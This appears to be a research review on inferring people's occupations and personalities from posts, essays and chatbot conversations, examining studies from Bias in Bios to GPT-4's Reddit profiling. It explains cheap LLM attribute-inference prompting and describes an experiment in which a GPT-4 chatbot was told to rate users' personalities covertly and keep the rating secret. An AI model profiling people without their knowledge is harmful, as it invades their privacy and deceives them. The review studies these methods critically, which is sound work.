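People write about things in their jobs that others rarely mention. One message about a leaking roof is weak evidence that someone is a roofer, since homeowners have leaking roofs too, but someone who discusses a different leaking roof every week is probably a roofer. By contrast, nearly everyone gets angry, so a personality classifier has to compare how often people use angry words, and the strongest link between a word category and a self-rated trait in the earlier table was only -.14.

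Relying on topic also causes mistakes. Both patients and oncologists write about chemotherapy, and a keen home cook may write more about food than a chef does. Context can help, because people in different industries use the same word differently. Pappas and Mihalcea found that "food" was close in meaning to "local" and "produce" among bloggers in farming and the environment, and to "delicious" and "pastries" among those in tourism.

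Style also varies between industries, but less. Words for positive emotions made up 3.6% of the text by fashion bloggers, the highest share, and 2.6% of the text by technology bloggers, the lowest. The ranking of industries was similar for men and women. Personality classifiers tend to treat such words as a sign of agreeableness, so they may rate a fashion blogger as more agreeable than a programmer simply because people use words like "pretty" more often when writing about clothes.

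### From posts to dialogue

Lines of conversation are short, and many contain no clue to the speaker's job. *Listening between the Lines* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2019) introduced neural networks called Hidden Attribute Models, designed to find those that do. Some of these networks use attention, a way of learning which parts of the input to weight more heavily.

One version works in four steps:

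1. It turns each word into 300 numbers that represent its meaning, and gives the word a score between 0 and 1 using weights learned in training.
2. It converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the words of each utterance.
3. It does the same with the utterances, to get one list of numbers for the speaker.
4. A final layer turns that list into a probability for every profession.

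The weight of a word is:

attention weight = exp(score) / sum of exp(score) over all words in the utterance

The researchers removed very common words in advance, which would reduce the invented line "Guard the barracks until Tuesday" to "guard", "barracks" and "Tuesday". If these scored .90, .95 and .10, their weights would be .40, .42 and .18, compared with .33 each in a plain average. No word can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, because the scores stay between 0 and 1. A second version uses pairs of neighbouring words and applies attention only to combine utterances.

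Tigunova and colleagues tested the models on three kinds of text:

- **Films.** Crowdworkers read films' Wikipedia articles and labelled the characters' professions. The researchers kept 1,405 characters for whom at least two of three workers agreed, with 43 professions, including "criminal" and "child". Some disagreements were reasonable: Batman is both a superhero and a businessman.
- **PersonaChat.** In this collection, crowdworkers chatted while playing a character from a five-sentence description, such as "I am an artist". It supplied 1,147 characters with a profession, and three or four utterances from each per conversation.
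- **Reddit.** The researchers searched two general forums for users who had written "I am a" followed by a profession, and who had between 20 and 100 posts. Annotators checked the labels of about 400 test users.

The models ranked all the professions for each speaker. The researchers scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right profession comes first, 1/2 when it comes second, 1/3 when third, and so on. In the table, the first figure is the average over people, and the second gives every profession equal weight.

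| Method | Films | PersonaChat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word clusters and Gaussian process, as in the Twitter study | .25 / .13 | .59 / .46 | .27 / .17 |
| Simple neural network | .47 / .20 | .86 / .77 | .46 / .23 |
| Hidden Attribute Model, plain averages | .39 / .37 | .86 / .91 | .34 / .22 |
| Attention to words and utterances | .39 / .34 | .94 / .93 | .43 / .42 |
| Word pairs, attention to utterances | .43 / .50 | .90 / .93 | .51 / .40 |

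Attention clearly helped on Reddit. In the films, attention to words and utterances did no better than plain averages, but the version that used word pairs did better. The simple network had the highest average score across film characters but did badly when rare professions counted as much as common ones, so it was probably good mainly at common professions such as criminals. PersonaChat was easy because its players had instructions to mention the facts in their descriptions, and different players used the same descriptions.

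The attention weights also help explain some errors. For a soldier in a film, the model gave high weight to "mission", "barracks" and "colonel". But the words it associated most with waiters included "stalkers" and "murdered", apparently because of a single film character who was a waiter.

A program that only looks for stated jobs would miss most of these characters' professions. Tigunova and colleagues calculated the best score such a program could get on the films. They gave it full marks whenever a character's lines contained the right profession or a synonym, such as "sergeant" for military personnel, and let it guess at random otherwise. It scored .21, compared with .43 for the best attention model. With professions weighted equally, the scores were .20 and .50.

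The extractor's score of .21 implies that only about 17% of the characters ever name their own profession. The researchers undervalued random guesses, crediting each with about .05 when the average of 1/rank over 43 places is .10. Correcting this raises the extractor's score only to about .26, still far below the score for inference. Real people may name their jobs more often than film characters, whose costumes can show what they do. The researchers couldn't run a fair version of the test on PersonaChat or Reddit because the labels there came from explicit statements.

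The models did not transfer well between kinds of conversation. The version with attention to words and utterances scored .94 on PersonaChat when trained on it, but .21 when trained on Reddit. On films, its score fell from .39 to .21.

### Professions missing from the training data

An ordinary classifier will never predict "barista" if nobody in its training data is one, even for someone who often mentions using a milk steamer. Official schemes list several hundred occupations, so it is hard to find enough labelled people for each.

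*CHARM* (Tigunova, Yates and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by combining a classifier with a search engine. The classifier picks out words in a user's posts that seem to be about work, which for a student might be "library", "studied", "exam" and "grades". The search engine uses these words to search a collection of web pages, each labelled with a profession, and ranks the professions by how well their pages match. Adding a profession therefore requires some web pages about it, but no posts from people who practise it.

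Nobody had marked which words the first part should choose, so the researchers trained it by trial and error. It tried different words and got a higher reward when the search ranked the right profession higher. It can apply what it learns from doctors' writing to students' writing, for example that the place where somebody "stayed late" may be informative.

The test used 6,000 Reddit users with 71 professions. This time the researchers removed the posts where users stated their job. For professions missing from the training data, the system's best mean reciprocal rank was .41, with each profession weighted equally. Random guessing would score about .07. The best alternative that used a general-purpose keyword finder scored lower, at .26, partly because the finder chose words like "people", "first" and "thanks".

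When all 71 professions did appear in training, the new system scored .49, about the same as a fine-tuned transformer at .50. A Hidden Attribute Model from 2019 scored .32, and the Twitter study's method scored only .09, barely better than guessing. That method may have done badly partly because it had less text to work with than the thousands of tweets per person it was designed for. *Low-resource Personal Attribute Prediction from Conversation* (2022) left the method out of its comparisons because it had done so poorly on conversations.

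The remaining mistakes were often near misses. The system labelled dentists, nurses and surgeons as doctors, and accountants as brokers.

### Errors that follow gender

Some people are harder to identify because they are unusual for their profession. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) studied this with 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence like "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers took the occupation from that sentence and the gender from the pronouns, then trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest of the text.

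A classifier based on word counts recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test and 11.6% of those it recognised. Across occupations, the difference between the proportions of women and men it recognised correlated at .85 with the share of women in the occupation, so in mostly female jobs it tended to miss men more often than women.

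Training a classifier only to maximize accuracy can produce this. Suppose a biography mentions patients and operations and fits a surgeon and a nurse equally well. If the training data contain equally many of each, and 15% of the surgeons and 90% of the nurses are women, the word "she" makes "nurse" six times as likely as "surgeon". Guessing "nurse" is then the most accurate choice for such biographies that use "she", but it misclassifies every female surgeon among them.

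De-Arteaga and colleagues checked that the classifiers used such words by removing first names and swapping the pronouns. This changed the predicted occupation for between 4.6% and 12.2% of people, depending on the type of classifier.

They then trained new classifiers without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs". Overall accuracy stayed about the same and the gender gaps shrank, but the correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation fell only from .85 to .74 for the word-count classifier. A separate classifier could still predict gender from the remaining text with up to 68.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%, using words such as "husband", "mother" and "women". Some of the remaining gap might also come from differences between men's and women's specialities within an occupation.

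Newer models still have this gender bias. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reports that language models fine-tuned on such biographies recognise surgeons more reliably when the text uses "he". Users seldom call themselves "she" in chats with an assistant, but many mention a husband, which may affect predictions in the same way.

### Predicted personality across professions

If certain jobs attract certain kinds of people, a model could use personality to guess occupation, or the reverse. In *Social media-predicted personality traits and values can help match people*, Kern, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) looked for such links among 128,279 Twitter users whose profiles named a total of 3,513 occupations. The researchers inferred personality from up to 200 of each person's latest tweets rather than from questionnaires. They used IBM's Watson Personality Insights, a commercial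 service that predicted the Big Five traits and five personal values, such as helping others or tradition.

The predicted profiles differed a lot between some professions. The most productive programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, scored high on openness and low on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Professional tennis players showed the opposite pattern on all four traits. Less active programmers had profiles much like everyone else's.

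Kern and colleagues then tried to predict occupation from the ten scores alone. They used ten large occupations, including teachers, software engineers and executive chefs, with 955 people in each. All five of their classifiers were right more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The most common mix-ups were between school principals and superintendents, and between data scientists and software engineers.

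Personality alone is unlikely to explain accuracy that high. Telling two equally common jobs apart 70% of the time from one trait would require their average scores to differ by about one standard deviation, and sorting people into ten jobs is much harder. The predicted scores are also imprecise. If Watson was about as accurate as the best Facebook model, with a correlation near .4, a real difference of one standard deviation would shrink to about .4 standard deviations in its scores.

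The personality scores probably partly reflected the topics of users' tweets. Watson computed the scores from tweets that were partly about work, and in the Facebook study by Park and colleagues, "computer" and "chemistry" were typical of users the model rated introverted. A sociable chemist who tweets about chemistry could get a low extraversion score because of her job, and a second classifier could then use that score to predict her occupation.

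Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *What the Language You Tweet Says About Your Occupation*, also found different Big Five levels across eight job categories, but they too inferred personality from tweets. Some of the link between personality and occupation is surely real, since Kern and colleagues cite earlier research finding distinctive personality profiles in various occupations. To find out how much of it is real, researchers would need to give the same questionnaire to chemists who tweet about chemistry and chemists who don't.

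## Language models asked to profile the author of existing text

Unlike the classifiers in the last two sections, a general language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of ordinary text. Doing this well requires learning facts about the world, for instance that people who keep mentioning FEMA, the American disaster agency, often work in emergency management. The model uses such facts when prompted to guess an author's job.

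### From clue to guess

In 2023, Staab and colleagues wrote a prompt for inferring an author's attributes from text. Researchers still use versions of it, including one in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026). The prompt describes the model as an expert investigator, proposes a guessing game, and then presents the author's comments. For each attribute, the model has to reason step by step and then give its three best guesses. It picks from a list for attributes such as income, but answers in its own words for occupation.

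The model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, based on the prompt and what it has already written, without looking the author up. If the prompt asks for reasoning first, the guesses can build on that reasoning. For example, once the model has written that hook turns are typical of Melbourne, it is likely to give "Melbourne" as the location.

Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, give a real example of inferring occupation. A Twitter user mentions reviewing new FEMA courses, teaching a course on the Incident Command System, and helping to test a state's response to a cyber attack. Anyone whose house has flooded might mention FEMA. Many firefighters and police officers learn the Incident Command System, a standard way of organising an emergency response, but few people teach it. Helping to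 run a statewide exercise suggests planning rather than front-line work. So "emergency manager" is the best guess, with "fire officer" a reasonable second. The user had also tweeted about being "an internationally Certified Emergency Manager", so the occupation could be identified without the other clues.

The four models had to choose from 38 groups based on the American occupational scheme. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the researchers' label, "other protective service workers". GPT-4o chose counsellors and social workers, DeepSeek-V3 chose firefighters, and Llama 3.2 answered "public service", which isn't on the list.

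Davoudi and colleagues think that a #SelfCare hashtag misled GPT-4o and that tweets about severe weather misled DeepSeek. This is speculation, because their prompt told the models to return a category without explanation. All four models may have identified the job but differed in how they categorized it. The researchers' label is also debatable, because the official scheme lists emergency management directors under management.

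### What GPT-4 got right on Reddit

Most of this work starts from the 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues, who tested nine models on the 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct, compared with 66% for the largest Llama 2 model and 51% for the smallest. The table shows how many labels of each kind went into GPT-4's score.

| Attribute | Labels scored | First guess correct |
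|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

The 85.5% figure mostly reflects attributes other than occupation. Sex and location make up nearly half of the labels, and random guessing would get sex right half the time. Occupation makes up 7%. GPT-4 got 53 of the 74 occupations right, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on occupation is wide, from about 60% to 81%.

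Those 74 were also mostly easy cases, because the labels came from readers of the same profiles. After the researchers dropped five occupation labels they weren't sure of, 43 had the lowest hardness score, 26 had the next lowest, and five were harder. The paper's example of the lowest level is a comment containing the words "i am an enterpreneur", labeled "Entrepreneur". The result on these 74 therefore provides almost no evidence about subtler cases.

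The choice of forums also helped, because the comments came from 381 forums that the researchers picked as places where people were likely to reveal personal attributes, including forums for particular cities and one about breastfeeding. Someone who posts only about chess would reveal much less.

Other parts of the design made the test harder. Across all attributes, 51 of the labels depended on forum names, which the models weren't given. An answer that was right but less specific than the label got no credit, so "engineer" would not count if the label was "civil engineer".

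The labelling seems careful. A second person labelled about a quarter of the data, and where both labellers were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 attributes, with only seven serious conflicts. GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222, though both labellers could still be wrong about the author.

The researchers also checked whether the models remembered the comments from their training. They gave most of the models the beginnings of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. Only a handful of the completions closely matched the originals, and these were things like well-known jokes and website addresses, so memorization probably doesn't explain the results.

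The experiment doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would correctly guess a random Reddit user's occupation. If it failed on everyone without a usable occupation label, it would be correct for 53 of 520 people, or 10%. The true figure is probably well above that and below 72%.

### Fifty tweets and an official list of jobs

Davoudi and colleagues ran a test closer to normal classification. They labelled the occupations of 383 Twitter users from their profile descriptions and tweets, then gave each language model 50 tweets per user but not the profile description. They also tested several older methods, including the word clusters and Gaussian process from the 2015 Twitter study.

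| Method | 18 groups | 38 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 78.3% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 71.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.6% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.2, prompted | 35.8% | 2.6% |
| BART, a small transformer, fine-tuned | 70.1% | 50.7% |
| Word counts with decision trees | 55.8% | 32.5% |
| Word clusters and Gaussian process | 22.1% | 13.0% |

The best prompted model beat every trained one, but the comparison favours prompting. The Gaussian process originally learned from about 5,000 people, but here it had at most a few hundred. BART learned from a fifth of the labelled data and still came within about eight points of Gemini on the 18 groups. The trained models' scores on those groups all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 77, so the researchers probably tested them on only about 77 users. With so few users, an eight-point gap could easily be chance.

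The users were also unusual in that each had a verified account, more than 500 followers and at least 200 original tweets over about two years. Such people often tweet for professional reasons. Davoudi and colleagues don't report how many users were in the largest group, so it's hard to know how impressive 78% is. The most common mistakes were placing educators and managers in the group for arts, entertainment, sports and media, which suggests that this group was large or that famous educators' tweets resemble those of performers.

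Some errors were unavoidable because the 18 options overlapped. A manager, for example, fits "Management Occupations", "Management, Business, and Financial Occupations" and "Management, Business, Science, and Arts Occupations".

### Personality from posts, essays and interviews

The first large test of personality inference used Facebook posts. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) studied 1,000 users of the myPersonality app who had filled in a 100-item questionnaire. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 status updates (about 3,400 words in all) in batches of 20 and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each trait. They did this three times and averaged the scores. The correlation with self-ratings averaged .27 for GPT-3.5, .31 for GPT-4 and .29 for the two together. Far fewer than 200 posts were enough to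 achieve most of this accuracy.

Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, got similar results from essays. Psychology students spent 20 minutes writing down whatever came into their heads, and GPT-4o scored the texts. Adding questionnaire items or lists of adjectives to the prompt made almost no difference. The same model did worse on tweets by 294 people, and its openness scores did not correlate positively with their self-ratings. Those self-ratings came from a ten-item questionnaire with only two questions per trait, so some of the weakness is due to the questionnaire.

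Models have had more difficulty inferring personality from speech. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used recorded interviews with 555 Americans about stressful and happy events, 518 of whom had complete scores on the same ten-item questionnaire. Conscientiousness was the only trait for which any of the three models achieved a correlation above .15, and the highest was .25. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve the correlations. A mention of hook turns indicates that a writer is in Melbourne, but no comparable fact links a description of a bad week to a personality trait.

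*Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (2025), an earlier study of 102 people by the same three researchers, found even weaker correlations for GPT-4o, from -.06 to .18. The researchers had deleted common words from the interviews before giving them to the model. Lists of such words usually include "I" and "not", so the model may have had to infer personality without them.

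Two studies repeated these tests with newer models. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on the 518 interviews. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini on the student essays, but asked it only whether each student was high or low on a trait.

| Text | People | Model | Correlations across the five traits |
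|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 1,000 | GPT-4 | .26 to .33 |
| Student essays | 2,347 | GPT-4o | .24 to .28 |
| Tweets | 294 | GPT-4o | -.04 to .26 |
| Interviews | 518 | GPT-4.1 mini | .25 at best |
| Interviews | 518 | GPT-5 mini | -.09 to .16 |
| Student essays, high or low | 2,468 | GPT-5.4-mini | .12 to .22 |

The last row looks like a decline, but the high-or-low labels explain most of it. Cutting both the predictions and the true scores in half throws information away, and for normally distributed scores the correlation shrinks like this:

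correlation of the halves = (2 / π) × arcsin(r)

GPT-5.4-mini's correlations averaged .17 on two-way labels, which corresponds to .26 on the full scales. GPT-4o averaged .27 on nearly the same essays, so the newer model was about as good as the older one. If the labels split evenly, GPT-5.4-mini labeled about 61% of people correctly on conscientiousness and 52% on neuroticism, where guessing gets 50%.

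Harbison and Goel also compared five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on smaller samples, and none was consistently better than the others. On single Facebook posts, which averaged 17 words, only four of 50 correlations were statistically significant, when two or three would be expected by chance.

So there is no sign that newer models infer personality more accurately. But the 2026 studies used small versions, and the largest models of that year might do better. Accuracy also depends on the kind of text. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues note that Wright and colleagues found moderate agreement with self-ratings when people recorded their thoughts or kept video diaries.

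It is not yet clear whether newer models infer occupation more accurately. The 2026 paper by Davoudi and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and nobody has run a current model on the Reddit profiles under the same conditions. We have more reason to expect progress on occupation than on personality, because larger models tend to be better at recognizing obscure acronyms and trades.

### What training on labelled people adds

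Researchers can also train a language model as a classifier. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the roughly 104 remaining people. In the better of two runs, its predictions correlated with self-ratings at .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. The correlations for GPT-5 mini, prompted without fine-tuning, were .16 and .07.

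The correlation of .72 is suspiciously high. It equals the average correlation that Soto and John found when the same people filled in two long questionnaires about a week apart. Here an interview supposedly predicts a two-question scale just as well.

A fine-tuned model could produce such a result by learning to recognise which group a person belonged to. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, multiple sclerosis patients, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and members of the public, and each study had its own questions. If the groups' average scores differed, the model could give every firefighter the firefighters' average and do well in the test without being able to tell one firefighter from another.

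This explanation also fits a result from a simpler model that the researchers trained on different numbers of people. For conscientiousness, the model did best with the fewest people, reaching .58 after training on only 82. A model needs few examples to tell five groups apart but should need many to learn subtle signs of personality. Calculating correlations separately within each group would show whether this explanation is right.

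Some comparisons also put the prompted model at a disadvantage. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, Maharjan, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on numerical summaries of Reddit comments outperformed GPT-4o. But the prompt told GPT-4o to expect someone's answers to five questions rather than Reddit comments.

The fairest comparison is probably on Facebook, where both kinds of model analysed posts from myPersonality users. Park and colleagues' classifier averaged .38 and GPT-4 averaged .31, so training on tens of thousands of labelled people gave a modest improvement.

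A prompted model can be more accurate than one trained for the task when people mention the attribute more openly. Staab and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess the sex of 1,900 Twitter users from 100 tweets each, and it was right 90.2% of the time. The best entry in a 2018 competition on similar data, trained on 3,000 labelled users, had reached 82.2%.

### Trained classifier or prompted model

| | Trained classifier | Prompted model |
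|---|---|---|
| Labelled people | Needs them to learn | Needs none to guess, but some to check the guesses |
| Possible answers | Usually the labels in its training data | Anything it can put into words |
| What it uses | Patterns of words among the labelled authors | General knowledge, from acronyms to local slang |
| Error rate | Known for people like those in the test group | Unknown until someone tests that model on that kind of text |
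| Confidence | Researchers can check and adjust it on labelled people | A number the model writes when asked |
| Main source of bias | Who is in the labelled sample | The text it learned from, which outsiders usually can't inspect |
| Main cost | Collecting labelled data | Running the model for each person |
| Reasons | Word weights, at least in simple models | A written explanation |

GPT-4's speed and low cost remove an obstacle to profiling strangers. Two people spent about 112 hours in total labelling the Reddit profiles. GPT-4 processed them in under half an hour for about $20, or less than four cents each. To infer a different attribute, someone would only have to change a line of the prompt.

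A company that asks a model which customers are baristas would get a list, but nobody would know how often the guesses were wrong. Testing the model once may not be enough, since providers frequently revise and withdraw their models. Consistent answers can also be inaccurate. In the study by Zhu, Jin and Coifman, a version of GPT-4o gave nearly identical conscientiousness scores each time it read the same interviews, but these were only weakly related to the interviewees' own scores.

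The obvious remedy is to ask the model to rate its confidence, as Piastra and Catellani did for the tweets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trait | Correlation with self-ratings | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | -.03 | .79 |
| Extraversion | .10 | .80 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .66 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .66 |
| Neuroticism | .27 | .70 |

GPT-4o reported the most confidence on the two traits it judged least accurately. When the researchers gave it fewer tweets, the correlations fell towards zero, but its stated confidence stayed fairly high. On the essays, GPT-4o reported more confidence when it gave someone a high score, but those scores were no more accurate.

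*GraphProfiler* (2026), a study of how models infer sensitive attributes, uses a prompt designed to prevent overconfident guessing. The model can answer "Unknown", must rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and is told not to guess from stereotypes. This seems better than requiring three guesses about everyone, but it relies on the model recognising when it has too little evidence, which GPT-4o failed to do with the tweets.

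An instruction to avoid stereotypes is also hard to enforce. Peters and Matz found that both GPT models rated women as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable than men. On the questionnaires, women scored higher only on agreeableness and neuroticism, and the models' ratings showed no difference in neuroticism. On three of the traits, the models' ratings were also further from self-ratings for men than for women. The models ranked men against other men about as well as they ranked women against other women, so the bias would mainly distort comparisons between men and women. It might come from stereotypes in the training text or from real differences in how men and women write on Facebook, and the study can't separate the two.

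Harbison and Goel found that language models' written reasons for their ratings are unreliable guides, though they seem to be an advantage over a table of word weights. GPT-4o-mini rated 226 graduate students as high or low in extraversion from their introductions on a course forum and explained each rating. About half of the explanations relied only on language or emotional tone. When the researchers asked for that kind of reason, the share rose to 68%, with no consistent gain in accuracy across the models they tested. Under the original prompt, the model mentioned sport or fitness in 14 explanations for correct "high" ratings and 14 for incorrect ones.

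To find out what the predictions depended on, the researchers replaced numbers and most topic words with underscores, but kept grammatical words and words for emotions and thinking. For example, the invented line "I was so nervous before the chemistry exam" would become roughly "I was so nervous before the _". On the student introductions, GPT-4o-mini's correlation for extraversion fell from .23 to .06, apparently because it had relied on the activities that students listed. On the essays, GPT-5.4-mini's correlation for conscientiousness fell from .22 to .12, while its correlation for agreeableness stayed at .15.

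A model's stated reasons are more useful for guesses about occupation than for guesses about personality, because a reader can check them. If a model writes that someone is an emergency manager because they teach the Incident Command System, the reader can look up who teaches it. The reader has nothing similar to look up when a model writes that someone is probably extraverted because they use lively language. A reason that can be checked can be good evidence for a guess even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

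### Why jobs seem so much easier than personality

GPT-4 got 72% of the Reddit occupations right, while its Facebook correlation of .31 corresponds to about 60% on a high-or-low split, where guessing gets 50%. Part of that gap is real, because clues to a job can be very strong. The strength of a clue depends on how much more often people with the attribute produce it:

odds after the clue = odds before × (share of people with the attribute who write it / share of others who write it)

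Suppose one adult in 1,000 is an emergency manager, and one in five emergency managers tweets about FEMA courses, compared with one in 10,000 other people. Such a tweet multiplies the odds that the writer is an emergency manager by 2,000, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 67%. Now suppose half of people count as high in neuroticism, and 50% of them complain about dreading an email in a given month, compared with 40% of everyone else. Such a complaint multiplies the odds that the writer is high in neuroticism by only 1.25, which raises the probability from 50% to 56%.

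Ten independent clues of the second kind would bring it to 90%. But someone who dreads an email, sleeps badly and snaps at a colleague in the same week may just be having a bad week. Those three clues together are much weaker evidence than three independent ones, so more text helps mainly when it covers different situations.

The rest of the gap comes from differences between the tests. The Reddit test scored occupation only for people whose job a careful reader could find in their comments, while the Facebook test scored personality for everyone, including people who posted only song lyrics. GPT-4 would have scored much higher on personality if researchers had kept only the users whose temperament seemed obvious to a reader and used that reader's opinion as the right answer. It would almost certainly have scored lower on occupation if they had asked all 520 Reddit users what they did for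 a living and scored its guesses for all of them.

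## Experiments in which people talk to a chatbot that judges them

The models in the last section used only text that people had already written, but a chatbot can also ask follow-up questions. If a user complains about a bad week, the chatbot can ask whether most weeks are like that, and the answer would reveal far more about neuroticism than the complaint does.

### One model with three instructions

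Peters and colleagues tested how much this helps. They recruited 566 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In February 2024, each participant sent 15 messages to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and then filled in the BFI-2. Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about.

Each participant met one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in their instructions:

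- The assessor had to hold a natural conversation while rating the user's Big Five traits, and to keep the rating secret.
- The acquaintance had to get to know the user as if they had just met, and get a sense of their character.
- The assistant's whole instruction was "You are a helpful assistant."

The researchers also told some participants to chat as they would with a new acquaintance, and the others to use the chatbot as they would normally use ChatGPT. They randomly assigned people to these combinations, forming six groups of about 94. GPT-4 then rated each user from the transcript.

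The table gives the correlations with the questionnaire. In each cell, the first figure is for participants who had to chat and the second for those who used the chatbot as they liked.

| Trait | Assessor | Acquaintance | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .34 / .48 | .17 / .32 | .20 / .02 |
| Conscientiousness | .33 / .38 | .23 / .07 | .00 / .06 |
| Extraversion | .59 / .50 | .26 / .11 | .10 / .09 |
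| Agreeableness | .47 / .25 | .37 / .18 | .21 / .18 |
| Neuroticism | .46 / .64 | .22 / .27 | .13 / .19 |
| Average | .44 / .45 | .25 / .19 | .13 / .11 |

The average correlation across both kinds of participant was .443 for the assessor, .218 for the acquaintance and .117 for the assistant. These correlations correspond to correctly classifying about 65%, 57% and 54% of participants as high or low on a trait.

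Most of the individual correlations could easily be off by .2 in either direction, so the drop from .47 to .25 for agreeableness may be chance. What the researchers told the participants made no significant difference overall. The averages are more precise. If the errors in the ten correlations behind each average were independent, its standard error would be about .03, and the assessor's lead would be far too large to be chance. The acquaintance's lead over the assistant is only about twice its standard error, so it is less certain.

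The assistant's transcripts contained a little information about personality. Four of its ten correlations were significantly above zero on the researchers' one-sided test, but only one would be on a stricter two-sided test.

The secret assessment didn't spoil the conversation. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the assessor about 5.2 for naturalness, compared with 5.5 for the acquaintance and 4.6 for the assistant. Peters and colleagues found no systematic pattern of significant differences between the assessor and the acquaintance. The assessment may still have made the experience slightly worse, since among participants who had to chat, the assessor scored slightly lower on all six questions about the experience. The questionnaire had no question about whether participants suspected an assessment.

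### What the questions contribute

People were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, and the same model rated them all with the same scoring prompt, so the differences in accuracy must come from the content of the transcripts. GPT-4 judged people far more accurately when it could choose questions to assess the Big Five traits. Acting as a friendly acquaintance helped much less, although that version also asked people about themselves.

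The assessor has an advantage partly because people more or less told it the answer. One item in the BFI-2 asks whether the respondent is outgoing and sociable. Someone who has just told a chatbot that she avoids parties has nearly answered that item, so the correlation partly measures whether she describes herself the same way twice within twenty minutes. Guessing her extraversion from a request for a spreadsheet formula would rely much less on self-disclosure. People may also write longer messages when a chatbot asks about their lives, which would help the assessor with almost any questions.

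A chatbot may not need to ask about personality to measure it. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, used transcripts from 133 people whom a chatbot had asked about their vocational interests (the kinds of work and activity that appeal to them). Personality scores from these transcripts agreed with questionnaire scores roughly as well as scores from questions designed to measure personality did.

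That seems to conflict with the acquaintance's weak results. Perhaps people describe themselves at some length in an interview about what they enjoy, but often don't in 15 turns of small talk. The sample is also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of question.

### Fifteen turns and months of use

The assistant's .117 is the figure closest to ordinary use, because people mostly open ChatGPT to get something done, and it responds to requests instead of interviewing them. The group closest to ordinary use, who used the plain assistant as they liked, averaged .109.

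Even that group's conversations differed from those in real life, because its members were paid to think of something to ask. Peters and colleagues point out that people with a genuine need might reveal more about their daily circumstances. Someone trying to get out of a lease, for example, will probably mention the flat, the landlord and the new job in another city. Each participant also had only one short conversation, on one day and in one mood.

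How much more would months of conversations reveal? Suppose a model rates a person separately after each of k conversations and averages the ratings. Let r be the accuracy from one conversation, and let ρ be the correlation between the ratings that the same people get from two different conversations. Then:

accuracy over k conversations = r × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) )

With r = .117 and an illustrative ρ of .2, accuracy would be .22 after ten conversations and .26 after a hundred. Further conversations would add almost nothing. If ρ were .5, accuracy could never exceed .17.

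Errors caused by a user's bad mood in one conversation average out over many, but a model that mistakes an interest in chemistry for a sign of introversion will make the same error every week. Peters and colleagues had only one conversation per person, so they couldn't measure ρ, and their experiment can't show how quickly accuracy grows with more conversations. Researchers need real chat histories to find that out.

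### Chatbots that conduct interviews

Other researchers want chatbots to assess personality openly, as an alternative to questionnaires or job interviews. In the largest of these studies, *How Well Can an AI Chatbot Infer Personality?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023), 1,444 students at an American university talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes and filled in a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The researchers then trained a model to predict the questionnaire scores from features of the students' answers to the chatbot.

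In the test sample, predicted and questionnaire scores correlated at .48 on average, and the predictions were acceptably reliable overall. As an assessor, GPT-4 came close to that correlation without being trained on people whose scores were known. The comparison isn't quite fair to either side, since the students' interviews were probably longer and a 300-item questionnaire is less noisy than a 60-item one.

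As with the Facebook model, the predicted scores for different traits overlapped, with an average correlation of .35. *Beyond Scales and Essays*, a preprint on personality interviews, reports the same weakness in its chatbot-based scores, which agreed well with questionnaires but didn't separate the traits as clearly.

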